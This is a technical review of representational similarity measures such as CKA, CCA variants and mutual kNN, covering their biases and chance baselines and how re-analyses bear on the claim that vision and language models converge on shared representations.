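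No measure does best on all the published tests. Linear CKA is excellent at matching convolutional layers but poor at detecting deleted directions, and PWCCA is roughly the reverse. The Procrustes distance is the most consistent measure in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, but it too fails on their hardest set. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes the same pattern across studies that compared scores with networks' behaviour. The results favour the Procrustes distance in some studies, both Procrustes and CKA in others, and GULP in others still.

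### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

In work published in 2022 and 2023, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour stays the same. According to the summary of their results in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe's *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA is sensitive to moving the activation vectors for a subset of inputs together in one direction. Targeted attacks can also raise or lower the score almost at will without affecting what the network does.

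A calculation shows how strong the first effect can be. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, each equal to +1 for half of 1,000 inputs and −1 for the other half, and a classifier assigns each input to a class by the sign of the first unit. The distance between two inputs in this layer is typically about 14. Now suppose the first unit's activation rises for a single input where it was +1, and nothing else changes. If it rises by 100, the CKA between the old and new layers is 0.67, and if it rises by 300, the CKA is 0.12. In both cases, the classifier still gives the same answer for all 1,000 inputs.

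CKA falls because one extreme point can create a direction with much more variance than any other. Other scores barely change. In the same example, 99 of the 100 canonical correlations remain exactly 1. Mutual kNN with k = 10 averages about 0.998 or above, because the change affects only the moved input's neighbours and the few neighbour lists that included it.

Targeted attacks are possible because CKA varies smoothly with the activations, so gradient descent can move the score towards a chosen value while a second term in the training objective keeps the network's outputs from changing. A low CKA therefore does not prove that two networks work differently, and a high one is weak evidence of similarity if someone trained a network to produce it. Ordinary training does not target CKA, so the attacks do not show how often misleading scores arise in practice. Outliers of the kind in the example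 are a more practical concern, since researchers can check for them before computing the score.

### Recurrent networks with shared solutions

Extra activity can also hide a match, a problem Qian and Pehlevan (2025) encountered in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own state back in at each step, tend to reach the same solution when trained on the same simple task. To make them find others, Qian and Pehlevan penalised a new network for being similar to an earlier one.

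They argued that CKA would be a bad choice for the penalty, because a network could satisfy it without changing its solution. In their derivation, the reference network solves the task using k directions of activity. The second network contains an exact rotated copy of that activity, plus many units that carry strong noise unrelated to the task. As the noise grows, the CKA between the two networks falls to at most about √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With three directions and 3,200 inputs, this bound is about 0.03.

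The second network still contains the first one's whole solution. A linear map from the noisy network to the reference network predicts the reference network perfectly, while a map in the other direction explains only k/n of the noisy network's variance, because the reference network can't predict the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used the first map for their penalty. The networks they trained this way differed in more than their scores. For example, some kept a running total through oscillating activity, whereas standard networks settle into a line of stable states.

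They also conclude that RSA falls to zero under strong noise, which holds for the version that uses a correlation but not for the cosine version they analyse. Under strong noise, the cosine between two lists of squared distances approaches the mean of the reference network's squared distances divided by their root mean square, and this ratio doesn't shrink as inputs are added. A correlation subtracts the mean from each list first, so its score does fall towards zero.

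The 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in trained networks. For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 recurrent networks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three widths, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds. One task was to remember the last non-zero value on each of three input channels. Each value was +1 or −1, so there were eight possible combinations to remember.

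They compared the networks using SVCCA and using fixed points, the states in which a network stays if its input doesn't change. In a representative network, eight stable fixed points stored the eight memories, and unstable ones between them directed activity from one memory to another. The researchers drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with links showing how likely the network was to move from one to the next after a small disturbance, and measured how much the graphs differed.

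SVCCA separated the networks by architecture and activation function, while the graphs were very similar across all of them. CKA gave similar results to SVCCA on whether the networks clustered this way. In this task, the scores reflected differences in geometry between networks that stored and updated their memories in much the same way. The networks were less alike in a second task, which required them to add up one of two noisy signals, as the arrangement of fixed points still differed by activation function.

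On the adding task, a trained and an untrained network could also have a higher SVCCA score than two trained networks with different activation functions. Only the trained networks could do the task, so the score reflected the choice of activation function more than the effects of training.

The fixed-point comparison has limitations too. It requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, and the researchers discarded the minority that didn't, which was less than 10% in the memory task. It also ignores the path that activity takes between fixed points. The study therefore shows that comparing geometry and comparing dynamics can give different results, but not that either is the true measure of similarity.

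### Sampling bias in wide layers

Random numbers provide the clearest known answer. If two matrices contain independent random values, they share nothing, and any similarity score above zero is an error. For ordinary linear CKA between such matrices, Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation that simplifies to

CKA ≈ √[ d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) ],

where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths. Each factor approaches 1 as the width outgrows the number of inputs.

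The error comes from including each input's similarity to itself. In a space with many more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so different inputs have a similarity close to zero, while each input's similarity to itself is large. Both similarity matrices then have large, nearly equal values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so they look alike even though the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

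Murphy and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of features. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, but increased the number of features in both matrices together. With 200 inputs and 8,192 features in each matrix, they obtained a CKA of 0.976, the value the approximation gives.

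| Inputs | Width of first matrix | Width of second matrix | CKA from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 250,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.996 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.976 |

In Murphy and colleagues' design, the score levels off near 0.71 because the reference matrix has a fixed width. The score approaches 1 only if both widths become much larger than the number of inputs. Comparing one layer with several others of different widths can produce a trend unrelated to what the layers represent.

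The usual correction replaces each HSIC term in CKA with an unbiased estimate:

HSICᵤ = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1′K̃1)(1′L̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1′K̃L̃1)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

K̃ and L̃ are the similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The first term compares the similarities between different inputs, and the other terms do the centring. The result, known as debiased CKA, can be negative. In both simulations it stayed close to zero, and in Tang and colleagues' example it fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

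Murphy and colleagues also used real recordings, comparing the layers of two image classifiers with the brain activity of people looking at the same images, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or magnetoencephalography (MEG). As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correctly ordered fMRI recordings than for the shuffled ones, and for MEG it was the same for both. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings of both kinds. For the correctly ordered recordings, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG.

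### What debiasing leaves in place

Trained networks concentrate much of their variance in a few directions, so their scores contain less of this bias than those of random matrices. Tang and colleagues measured the bias in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models. They compared the models' activations at layer 18 on 200 questions. They counted two versions of the same model as related, because one was derived from the other, and all other pairs as unrelated.

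| | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Debiasing lowered the average score for unrelated pairs by only 0.07, and their scores still overlapped with those of related pairs. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b had a debiased CKA of 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b.

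Tang and colleagues wanted to identify stolen models, and for that purpose the overlap is a failure. The measure may still track similarity correctly, because models that were not derived from each other may have learned similar things from similar data, which is what convergence would look like. Their set of unrelated pairs also includes two sizes of Qwen2.5, which come from the same developer and had one of the highest scores, 0.798, in a comparison of the base models alone. Knowing whether one model was derived from another does not establish whether the two have learned similar things, which is the question convergence researchers ask.

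In a further control, Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of the seven base models with random ones, and the average debiased CKA fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore increased similarity, but the untrained networks still scored far above zero. They received the same questions and had similar architectures, and debiasing does not remove similarity from these sources.

### How many inputs and units an estimate needs

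Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, because it is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is usually biased itself. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and that the same is true of the squared Procrustes distance. They instead study a distance built from the same parts:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y).

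The centred kernel distance (CKD) is zero when the two centred kernels are identical. Unlike CKA, it changes if one representation is rescaled. Here the similarity matrices are divided by the number of units, so recording more units doesn't by itself increase the distance. Harvey and colleagues also linked CKD to linear decoding, where it equals the average distance between two decoders' outputs.

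An unbiased estimate of CKD² exists even if both the inputs and the units are samples from larger populations. This is the normal situation in neuroscience, where a recording covers a small fraction of the neurons in a region. The estimator leaves out comparisons of an input with itself, as debiased CKA does, and also comparisons of a unit with itself. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

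CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of units sampled. The smallest of d₁, d₂ and the number of inputs limits the accuracy. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each of two animals, ε is 0.021. Doubling the number of images lowers it only to 0.0205, while doubling both sets of neurons lowers it to 0.011. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many inputs and units when the two representations are clearly different, and about twice as many when they are nearly identical.

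These are rates, not minimum sample sizes. Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant in the bound. They recommend estimating the error by repeatedly resampling both inputs and units. This method is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, and for that case they suggest alternatives such as a permutation test. The theory also assumes that units are drawn independently at random, which is rarely quite true of electrodes in a brain. For an artificial network whose units are all available, only the inputs need to be treated as a sample.

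The bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, as long as activations stay within reasonable limits. A few thousand photographs can therefore give a stable CKD, although they are far too few to estimate the mutual information between two wide layers without strong assumptions. This helps explain why researchers prefer kernel-based scores. But CKD measures a difference in geometry, and more data will not make it an estimate of shared information.

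### Why passing a test is not enough

One clear failure is enough to rule out an inference. The random-matrix simulations show that a high ordinary CKA is not evidence of shared content when the layers have many more units than the sample has inputs. A low CKA is not enough to show that two networks solve a task differently, given the noise and outlier examples. These conclusions hold for any network that meets the same conditions.

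A measure's success on tests with known answers does not easily carry over to comparisons between vision and language models. Most of these tests compare closely related representations, such as those from networks with the same architecture or from copies of one layer with parts removed. Vision and language models differ in inputs, objectives and architecture, and there is no independent record of what they have in common. To match a layer to its counterpart in a network with the same architecture, a measure only has to rank the counterpart above a few other layers. To claim that two models are converging, a researcher must also know what a rise in the similarity score from, say, 0.1 to 0.2 means, which layer matching does not test.

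The known answers can also be wrong. Ding and colleagues started from the intuition that changing the random seed leaves a representation essentially the same, then found that some seeds affected how well a classifier could use the representation. A measure that showed no difference between those networks would have passed their first test even though it missed a real difference.

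## Surveys of trained networks and the 2024 convergence claim

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from observational studies. Researchers score how similar trained networks are and look for a trend, such as larger or more accurate networks being more alike. Their conclusions depend on how they interpret the score.

### Early studies with CCA and CKA

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input generally settled first, although the very top layers were an exception.

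They also tested whether the directions that two networks share matter for the task. They trained two convolutional networks from different starting weights and used SVCCA to find the directions on which the networks agreed best. They then restricted a layer of 512 units to its top 25 shared directions. The network was nearly as accurate as before, without retraining. Keeping random units or the most active units instead required far more of them to reach the same accuracy. The shared directions were therefore almost enough for the task, though the remaining directions may still hold information that a network does not need to sort photographs into ten classes.

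Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five of each on CIFAR-10, using correct labels for the first group and random labels, which a network can only memorise, for the second. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the generalising networks were more alike than the memorising ones, but still clearly different from each other. The memorising networks were no closer to each other than to the generalising ones, even though all five had learned the same random labels. This fits the idea that learning real regularities leaves a network fewer possible solutions than memorising does.

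Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of the layers from a quarter to seven times the standard size. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. But width may have caused both the greater similarity and the higher accuracy. Morcos and colleagues note that very wide networks should be similar because, in the limit of infinite width, each unit behaves like a random draw from the same distribution over functions. That result applies to networks with random weights, so width can make networks alike without any learning.

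Training settings mattered too. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same layout but different learning rates. The networks formed five clusters by learning rate, even though their training losses were similar.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same width trend with linear CKA, which approached 1 as networks became wider and did so sooner in early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar, so width alone does not explain the similarity in early layers. In the layer just before the output, two CIFAR-10 networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions out of 64. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so much of what the networks shared in that layer may have been the categories people supplied as labels.

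### Exceptions to the width trend

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that greater capacity can also make networks less alike. The study used CKA to compare ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, at many widths and depths. Networks that were large relative to their training data contained a block, a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. A single direction held most of the variance in these layers, and each layer passed it on almost unchanged. Outside the blocks, networks of different widths and depths often had similar layers, but the representations within the blocks were unique to each network. With less training data, blocks appeared in narrower networks as well.

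Two such blocks can agree a great deal and still have a low CKA. Suppose two layers share 100 directions exactly, with equal variance along each, and each layer also has one private direction that holds 90% of that layer's variance. If the private directions are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared directions, the CKA is about 0.0001, although the average canonical correlation is 0.99.

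Untrained networks can also score highly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Tang and colleagues, however, found that debiased CKA was higher after training in their language models. A high CKA between trained models is therefore weak evidence of shared learning unless researchers compare it with the CKA of untrained models of the same design.

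Which layers agree also depends on how the networks differ. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison in which networks trained with and without labels had very similar middle layers but different final layers. In another, convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in early layers and were more alike in later ones. Kornblith and colleagues' networks, which differed only in their dataset, were more alike in early layers than in later ones.

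### Vision models and benchmark skill

In 2024, Huh and colleagues extended this work to a much more varied set of 78 vision models. They compared the models using mutual kNN, with k = 10, on 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes. To measure each model's skill, they trained a linear classifier on its representation for each of the 19 classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which range from natural photographs to specialised images. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance.

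Huh and colleagues grouped the models by the number of tasks each solved and averaged the similarity within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers concluded that competent models represent data in similar ways.

The cause is hard to identify because the models' skill varied along with their architecture and training data. The set contained 17 vision transformers, one untrained ResNet and 60 ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, many of them on synthetic images. Training on synthetic images may make a model both weak on photographs and unlike other models. Grouping models by the tasks they solve does not separate the effects of skill, architecture and training data.

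### Images and their captions

In their second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, with five kinds of training:

- classifying images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet
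- filling in missing patches of images (MAE)
- learning from images without labels or captions (DINOv2)
- matching images with captions (CLIP)
- matching images with captions, then fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

For each pair of models, they computed alignment in three steps:

1. Give the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and record one vector per input at every layer. For vision models this was the activation at a position that summarises the image, and for language models it was the average over the words and word fragments in the caption.
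2. Cut off unusually large activations, which are common in transformers, and scale each vector to unit length.
3. Compute mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.

Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text, and more capable vision models also aligned better with language models. The highest alignment score was 0.16.

CLIP models had the highest alignment, as expected from models trained on captions, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet lowered it. MAE and DINOv2 are better evidence of independent convergence because they learned from images alone, without captions or class labels that could have taught them how people describe images.

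The result also depends on how researchers summarise a caption. Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment when they used only the language model's activation for the last word or word fragment. The trend was similar, with slightly lower scores, when they placed the caption in a prompt that asked the model to complete a description of the image.

### How strong is a score of 0.16?

Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain".

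On average, a score of 0.16 means that an image and its caption have 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Chance would give about 0.1, so the overlap is roughly 16 times the chance level but still leaves more than eight of the ten neighbours different. The score alone cannot show what kind of agreement produced it. At least three different patterns would give about 0.16:

- **Shared topics only.** The gallery divides into 16 topics of 64 pairs each. Both models place every input among others on the same topic, but their choices of neighbours within the topic are unrelated. The expected score is 10/63, or 0.16.
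- **Complete agreement on a few inputs.** For 15% of the pairs, the models have identical neighbour lists. For the rest, they agree only by chance.
- **One or two shared neighbours for every input.** The models agree on very close matches, such as two pictures of the same building, and otherwise agree only by chance.

These patterns have different implications for convergence. In the first, the models share a coarse classification, and the topic supplies only 4 of the 10 bits needed to identify a pair. In the second, they share detailed structure in one part of the gallery. To tell the patterns apart, researchers would need to check how the overlap varies across inputs and which neighbours the models share.

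### The choice of mutual kNN

Huh and colleagues chose mutual kNN because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They also cited earlier researchers who had preferred other methods because CKA missed some aspects of representations.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" varied k, the number of nearest neighbours, in CKNNA, a hybrid measure that becomes CKA when k covers the whole gallery. It started with all 1,024 pairs and reduced k in stages. With large k, the relation between alignment and language-modelling skill was inconclusive. As k fell, the relation became more consistent across vision models. The plots show each trend relative to its own variation, so they show how consistent the trends were but not how large.

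One interpretation is that models increasingly place the same things closest together while still arranging unrelated things differently. That would be convergence, but of a narrower kind than Huh and colleagues' claim that models measure distance in increasingly similar ways. Mutual kNN discards the distances once it has found the neighbours.

Researchers who choose a measure after seeing a weak result from another are more likely to find a trend that depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing results for several alternative measures, although their vision-language results varied with the measure. Chance and the choice of the best layers may also affect neighbour overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and other re-analyses have since examined these effects.

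### Caption detail and language benchmarks

For the caption-length test described earlier, Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions from the Densely Captioned Images dataset. They instructed the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to summarise each description at several lengths while keeping as much of the important visual information as possible.

Alignment rises with caption length, which supports the idea that captions align better with images when they contain more of the information in the image. But longer captions also give the language model more words to average over, which could make its representations more stable. A control with captions of equal length but different amounts of visual detail would separate the two explanations.

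Huh and colleagues also checked whether alignment with vision predicts performance on language tasks. They compared each language model's alignment with DINOv2 to its scores on Hellaswag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They added newer models for this test, including LLaMA3, Gemma and Mistral. Models with higher alignment did better on both benchmarks. The relation was roughly linear for Hellaswag, while GSM8K scores rose more abruptly.

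Huh and colleagues expected to see this pattern if alignment reflects a more accurate model of reality. However, larger models with more training tend to improve on many measures at once, which could also explain the pattern. The correlation with GSM8K especially suggests this explanation, since arithmetic problems depend little on how scenes look. To show that alignment itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping a model's size and training data the same.

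*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that similarity among its language models was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, and in the layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision. This does not fit a simple link between similarity and skill. The paper concludes that the models share a way of representing their inputs but not the computation that turns those representations into answers.

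### World models

Huh and colleagues expected other kinds of data to follow the same trend as images and text. They cited work in which audio models roughly matched language models after a linear map, but noted that robotics had not converged as much.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Each model had a fixed vision encoder that turned images of the environment into representations, and a trained predictor that used the current representation and the planned actions to predict the next one. The encoders included four sizes of DINOv2, an MAE model, a ResNet, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The predictors all had the same six-layer transformer design. The five simulated environments included a maze, a pushing task and a rope.

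The researchers used the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 encoder as a fixed reference because it was the best overall at planning. They used mutual kNN, averaged over layers, to compare the other predictors with this reference after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 passes through the training data.

Predictors with other DINOv2 encoders were the most similar to the reference from the start. Those with SigLIP and MAE encoders became more similar during training in most environments, while the one with the ResNet encoder stayed near a low baseline. The pattern was broadly the same with the SigLIP or MAE predictor as the reference. It also persisted after 20, 30 and 50 passes, although the scores did not rise steadily.

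To check whether the similarity simply came from the encoders, which were already somewhat alike, Li, Ma and colleagues compared alignment between the encoders with alignment between the predictors. In most cases, the predictors were less aligned than the encoders after one pass, but their alignment had often risen again by the tenth. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over those passes, so they had not simply returned to the encoders' geometry. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models because it shows similarity increasing as networks learn a shared task.

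Every pair of predictors shared an architecture, an objective and an environment, so the study does not show what would happen if those differed. The low scores with the ResNet encoder may be due to its convolutional design, as the researchers suggest, but they tested only one such encoder, so they could not separate the effect of its design from that of other differences, such as its quality.

Similarity also did not consistently track skill. In the maze, the model with the ResNet encoder reached its goal in 76% of trials, compared with 72% to 74% for the models with the three larger DINOv2 encoders. Yet its predictor was the least similar to the reference, and theirs were the most similar. Li, Ma and colleagues likewise concluded that similarity was partly independent of planning ability.

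### From a score to a model of reality

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis goes well beyond the finding that better models share more neighbours. The table divides the inference into steps and compares each one with the evidence from the 2024 study.

| Step | Evidence in the 2024 study | What the data do not cover |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models share more neighbours | Scores on 1,000 scenes and 1,024 image-caption pairs | Larger and different galleries, and the effect of chance |
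| Capability makes models similar | Correlations across existing models | The separate effects of size, architecture and training data |
| Whole representations are converging | A very weak trend for CKA | Agreement beyond close neighbours |
| Convergence will continue to a common endpoint | Rising scores, up to 0.16 | Whether scores level off far below 1 |
| The endpoint is a statistical model of the events behind the data | A derivation from co-occurrence in an idealised world, and a test on colours | Whether large models have the predicted kernel for most of their inputs |
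| Those events are reality itself, not only the part that people record | No direct test | Systems whose data reflect different interests or senses |

The data are strongest for the first step. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. It also argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model. The same two models could score differently on a gallery of easily distinguished topics than on a gallery of similar scenes.

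The fourth step relies on extrapolation. Huh and colleagues measured language-modelling skill as 1 minus the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Real text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect language model would score below 1. If alignment kept rising linearly with this score, it would stop at some finite value when the score reached its maximum. The study does not show that this value would be close to full alignment.

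The fifth step also moves from measurements of which inputs have similar activations to a conclusion about a statistical model of events, which concerns what a network has learned about probabilities. The co-occurrence argument connects the two for ideal contrastive learners. For other networks, researchers would need to estimate co-occurrence in the training data and check whether it predicts the models' similarities, as Huh and colleagues did for colours.

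### The philosophical objection

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) challenge the last step by distinguishing two meanings of "representation". In machine learning, the word usually means any internal encoding of an input. In philosophy of mind, a state represents something only if it has content, meaning that it is about one thing and not another. They argue that similarity scores concern representation in the first sense, while a claim that models represent the structure of reality requires the second.

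Their main argument uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in poor light. Its activity correlates with both "dog" and "dog, or horse in poor light". The correlations cannot show which of these the state represents, or whether its response to the horse is an error.

The same problem applies to comparisons between networks. Suppose every outdoor photograph in a gallery is bright and every indoor one is dark. Two networks could have identical similarity matrices because both encode location, because both encode brightness, or because one encodes location and the other brightness. Adding dark outdoor photographs would separate these cases, but other correlated features would remain. Comparing images with captions rules out some explanations, since captions contain no pixels, but it does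 not settle whether the models share a representation of dogs or of how people photograph and describe dogs.

Landau and Keren discuss theories in which a state's content depends on its function. On one view, a state represents what it evolved to indicate. Language models did not evolve, but on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, functions can also arise through learning, as long as internal states reliably help a system succeed. Neural networks could therefore have representations in the philosophical sense. To show that they do, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry the content and how later parts of the network use them. Landau and Keren recommend studying representations in specific tasks and tracing the mechanisms inside models.

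Landau and Keren acknowledge that the hypothesis has a modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. They object to a stronger reading, which they think Huh and colleagues invite by comparing the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come ever closer to the truth. Huh and colleagues' derivation also allows the modest reading, since an "event" in it can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. If they intend only the modest reading, the disjunction problem does not refute their claim, but convergence would then be evidence about the statistics of the models' observations and not about what the models' internal states refer to.

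## Re-analyses with chance correction and other datasets

The 2024 comparison of vision and language models did not establish how much of each score was due to chance or whether the result would hold in a larger gallery. Four studies addressed these questions in 2026, with each later study responding to earlier ones. They reach different conclusions about what the models share, although many of their measurements are compatible.

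### How width and depth raise scores by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width. Suppose two unrelated layers have d₁ and d₂ units, and all the units are independent with a variance of 1. The chance baseline of linear CKA then follows in three steps:

1. The true covariance between any unit of one layer and any unit of the other is zero. Measured on n inputs, it differs from zero by chance, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1).
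2. There are d₁d₂ such pairs of units, so the expected sum of squared covariances, the numerator of CKA, is d₁d₂/(n − 1).
3. If n is much larger than the widths, the two terms in the denominator are about √d₁ and √d₂. The baseline is therefore about √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), or roughly d/n for two layers of equal width d.

For wider layers, the earlier approximation for random matrices applies. With 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA between a vision layer of 768 independent units and a language layer is about 0.46 if the language layer has 1,024 units, 0.57 if it has 3,200 and 0.62 if it has 8,192. Larger language models would therefore appear more aligned by chance alone.

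Width also inflates the scores of layers that do share information. If each unit has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other layer, and the units are otherwise independent, the true CKA is 0.25. But if the number of inputs is fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

The baseline of mutual kNN does not depend on width. If two representations of n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 0.0098.

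The other effect comes from depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is above their average, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, which raises the expected maximum. If chance scores are roughly normal, that maximum is at most about 3.5 standard deviations above the average for 144 pairs and 4.1 for 1,920 pairs. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller.

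Neither effect can explain much of the 2024 result for mutual kNN. If inputs contribute independently to the score, chance scores for 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.001. Choosing the best of 1,920 layer pairs would then raise the baseline from about 0.010 to at most about 0.014, far below the highest reported score of 0.16.

### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas for the baseline depend on assumptions about the activations, so the study estimates it by shuffling the data. For two models, the procedure is:

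1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffled order for all of that model's layers.
3. Compute all the pairs again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores in ascending order.
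6. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below the threshold.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. It lowers a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.20, and a mutual kNN score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.014 to 0.15. Because step 3 repeats the search for the best pair of layers, the threshold accounts for depth as well as width. In tests on synthetic data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

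The procedure assumes that any input could have been paired with any other, so if a gallery contains groups of related inputs, such as several photographs of one building, the shuffling has to preserve those groups. A calibrated score above zero shows only that the real pairing scores higher than wrong pairings do. Untrained networks can also score above chance, as Tang and colleagues' randomised language models did.

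### The Aristotelian hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies this procedure to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the original 1,024 image-caption pairs. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language models' capability before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
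| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration removed much of the trend with capability for the global measures but left it almost unchanged for the local ones. All 204 pairs of vision and language models still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models have something in common even by CKA. However, the calibrated CKA scores no longer increase steadily as language models improve.

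The study concludes that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can have different geometries. The main evidence from 2024 still holds, since it came from mutual kNN.

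According to the study, models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. It bases this on RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1, which responds only to very short distances and was no higher than chance for most pairs of models after calibration. But this test may have had little power to detect agreement. If the vectors have unit length, as in the original protocol, two images with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a kernel value of about two in a billion. Each input is then similar only to itself, which leaves almost no information about distances to compare. With a bandwidth of 0.5, models agreed more than expected by chance, although agreement stopped rising for the largest models.

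### Larger galleries

With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, a "local" neighbourhood is the closest 1% of the gallery. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this is too coarse to show that models agree on details. A small gallery may contain only one other picture of a car, which is then the nearest neighbour of a car photograph in both models because nothing closer is available. In a larger gallery, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

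To test this, they kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in galleries of up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. They first removed as many duplicates as they could. The vision model was DINOv2 and the language model was OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters. The table adds the chance baseline, calculated as k/(n − 1).

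| Gallery | k | Mutual kNN | Chance baseline | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |

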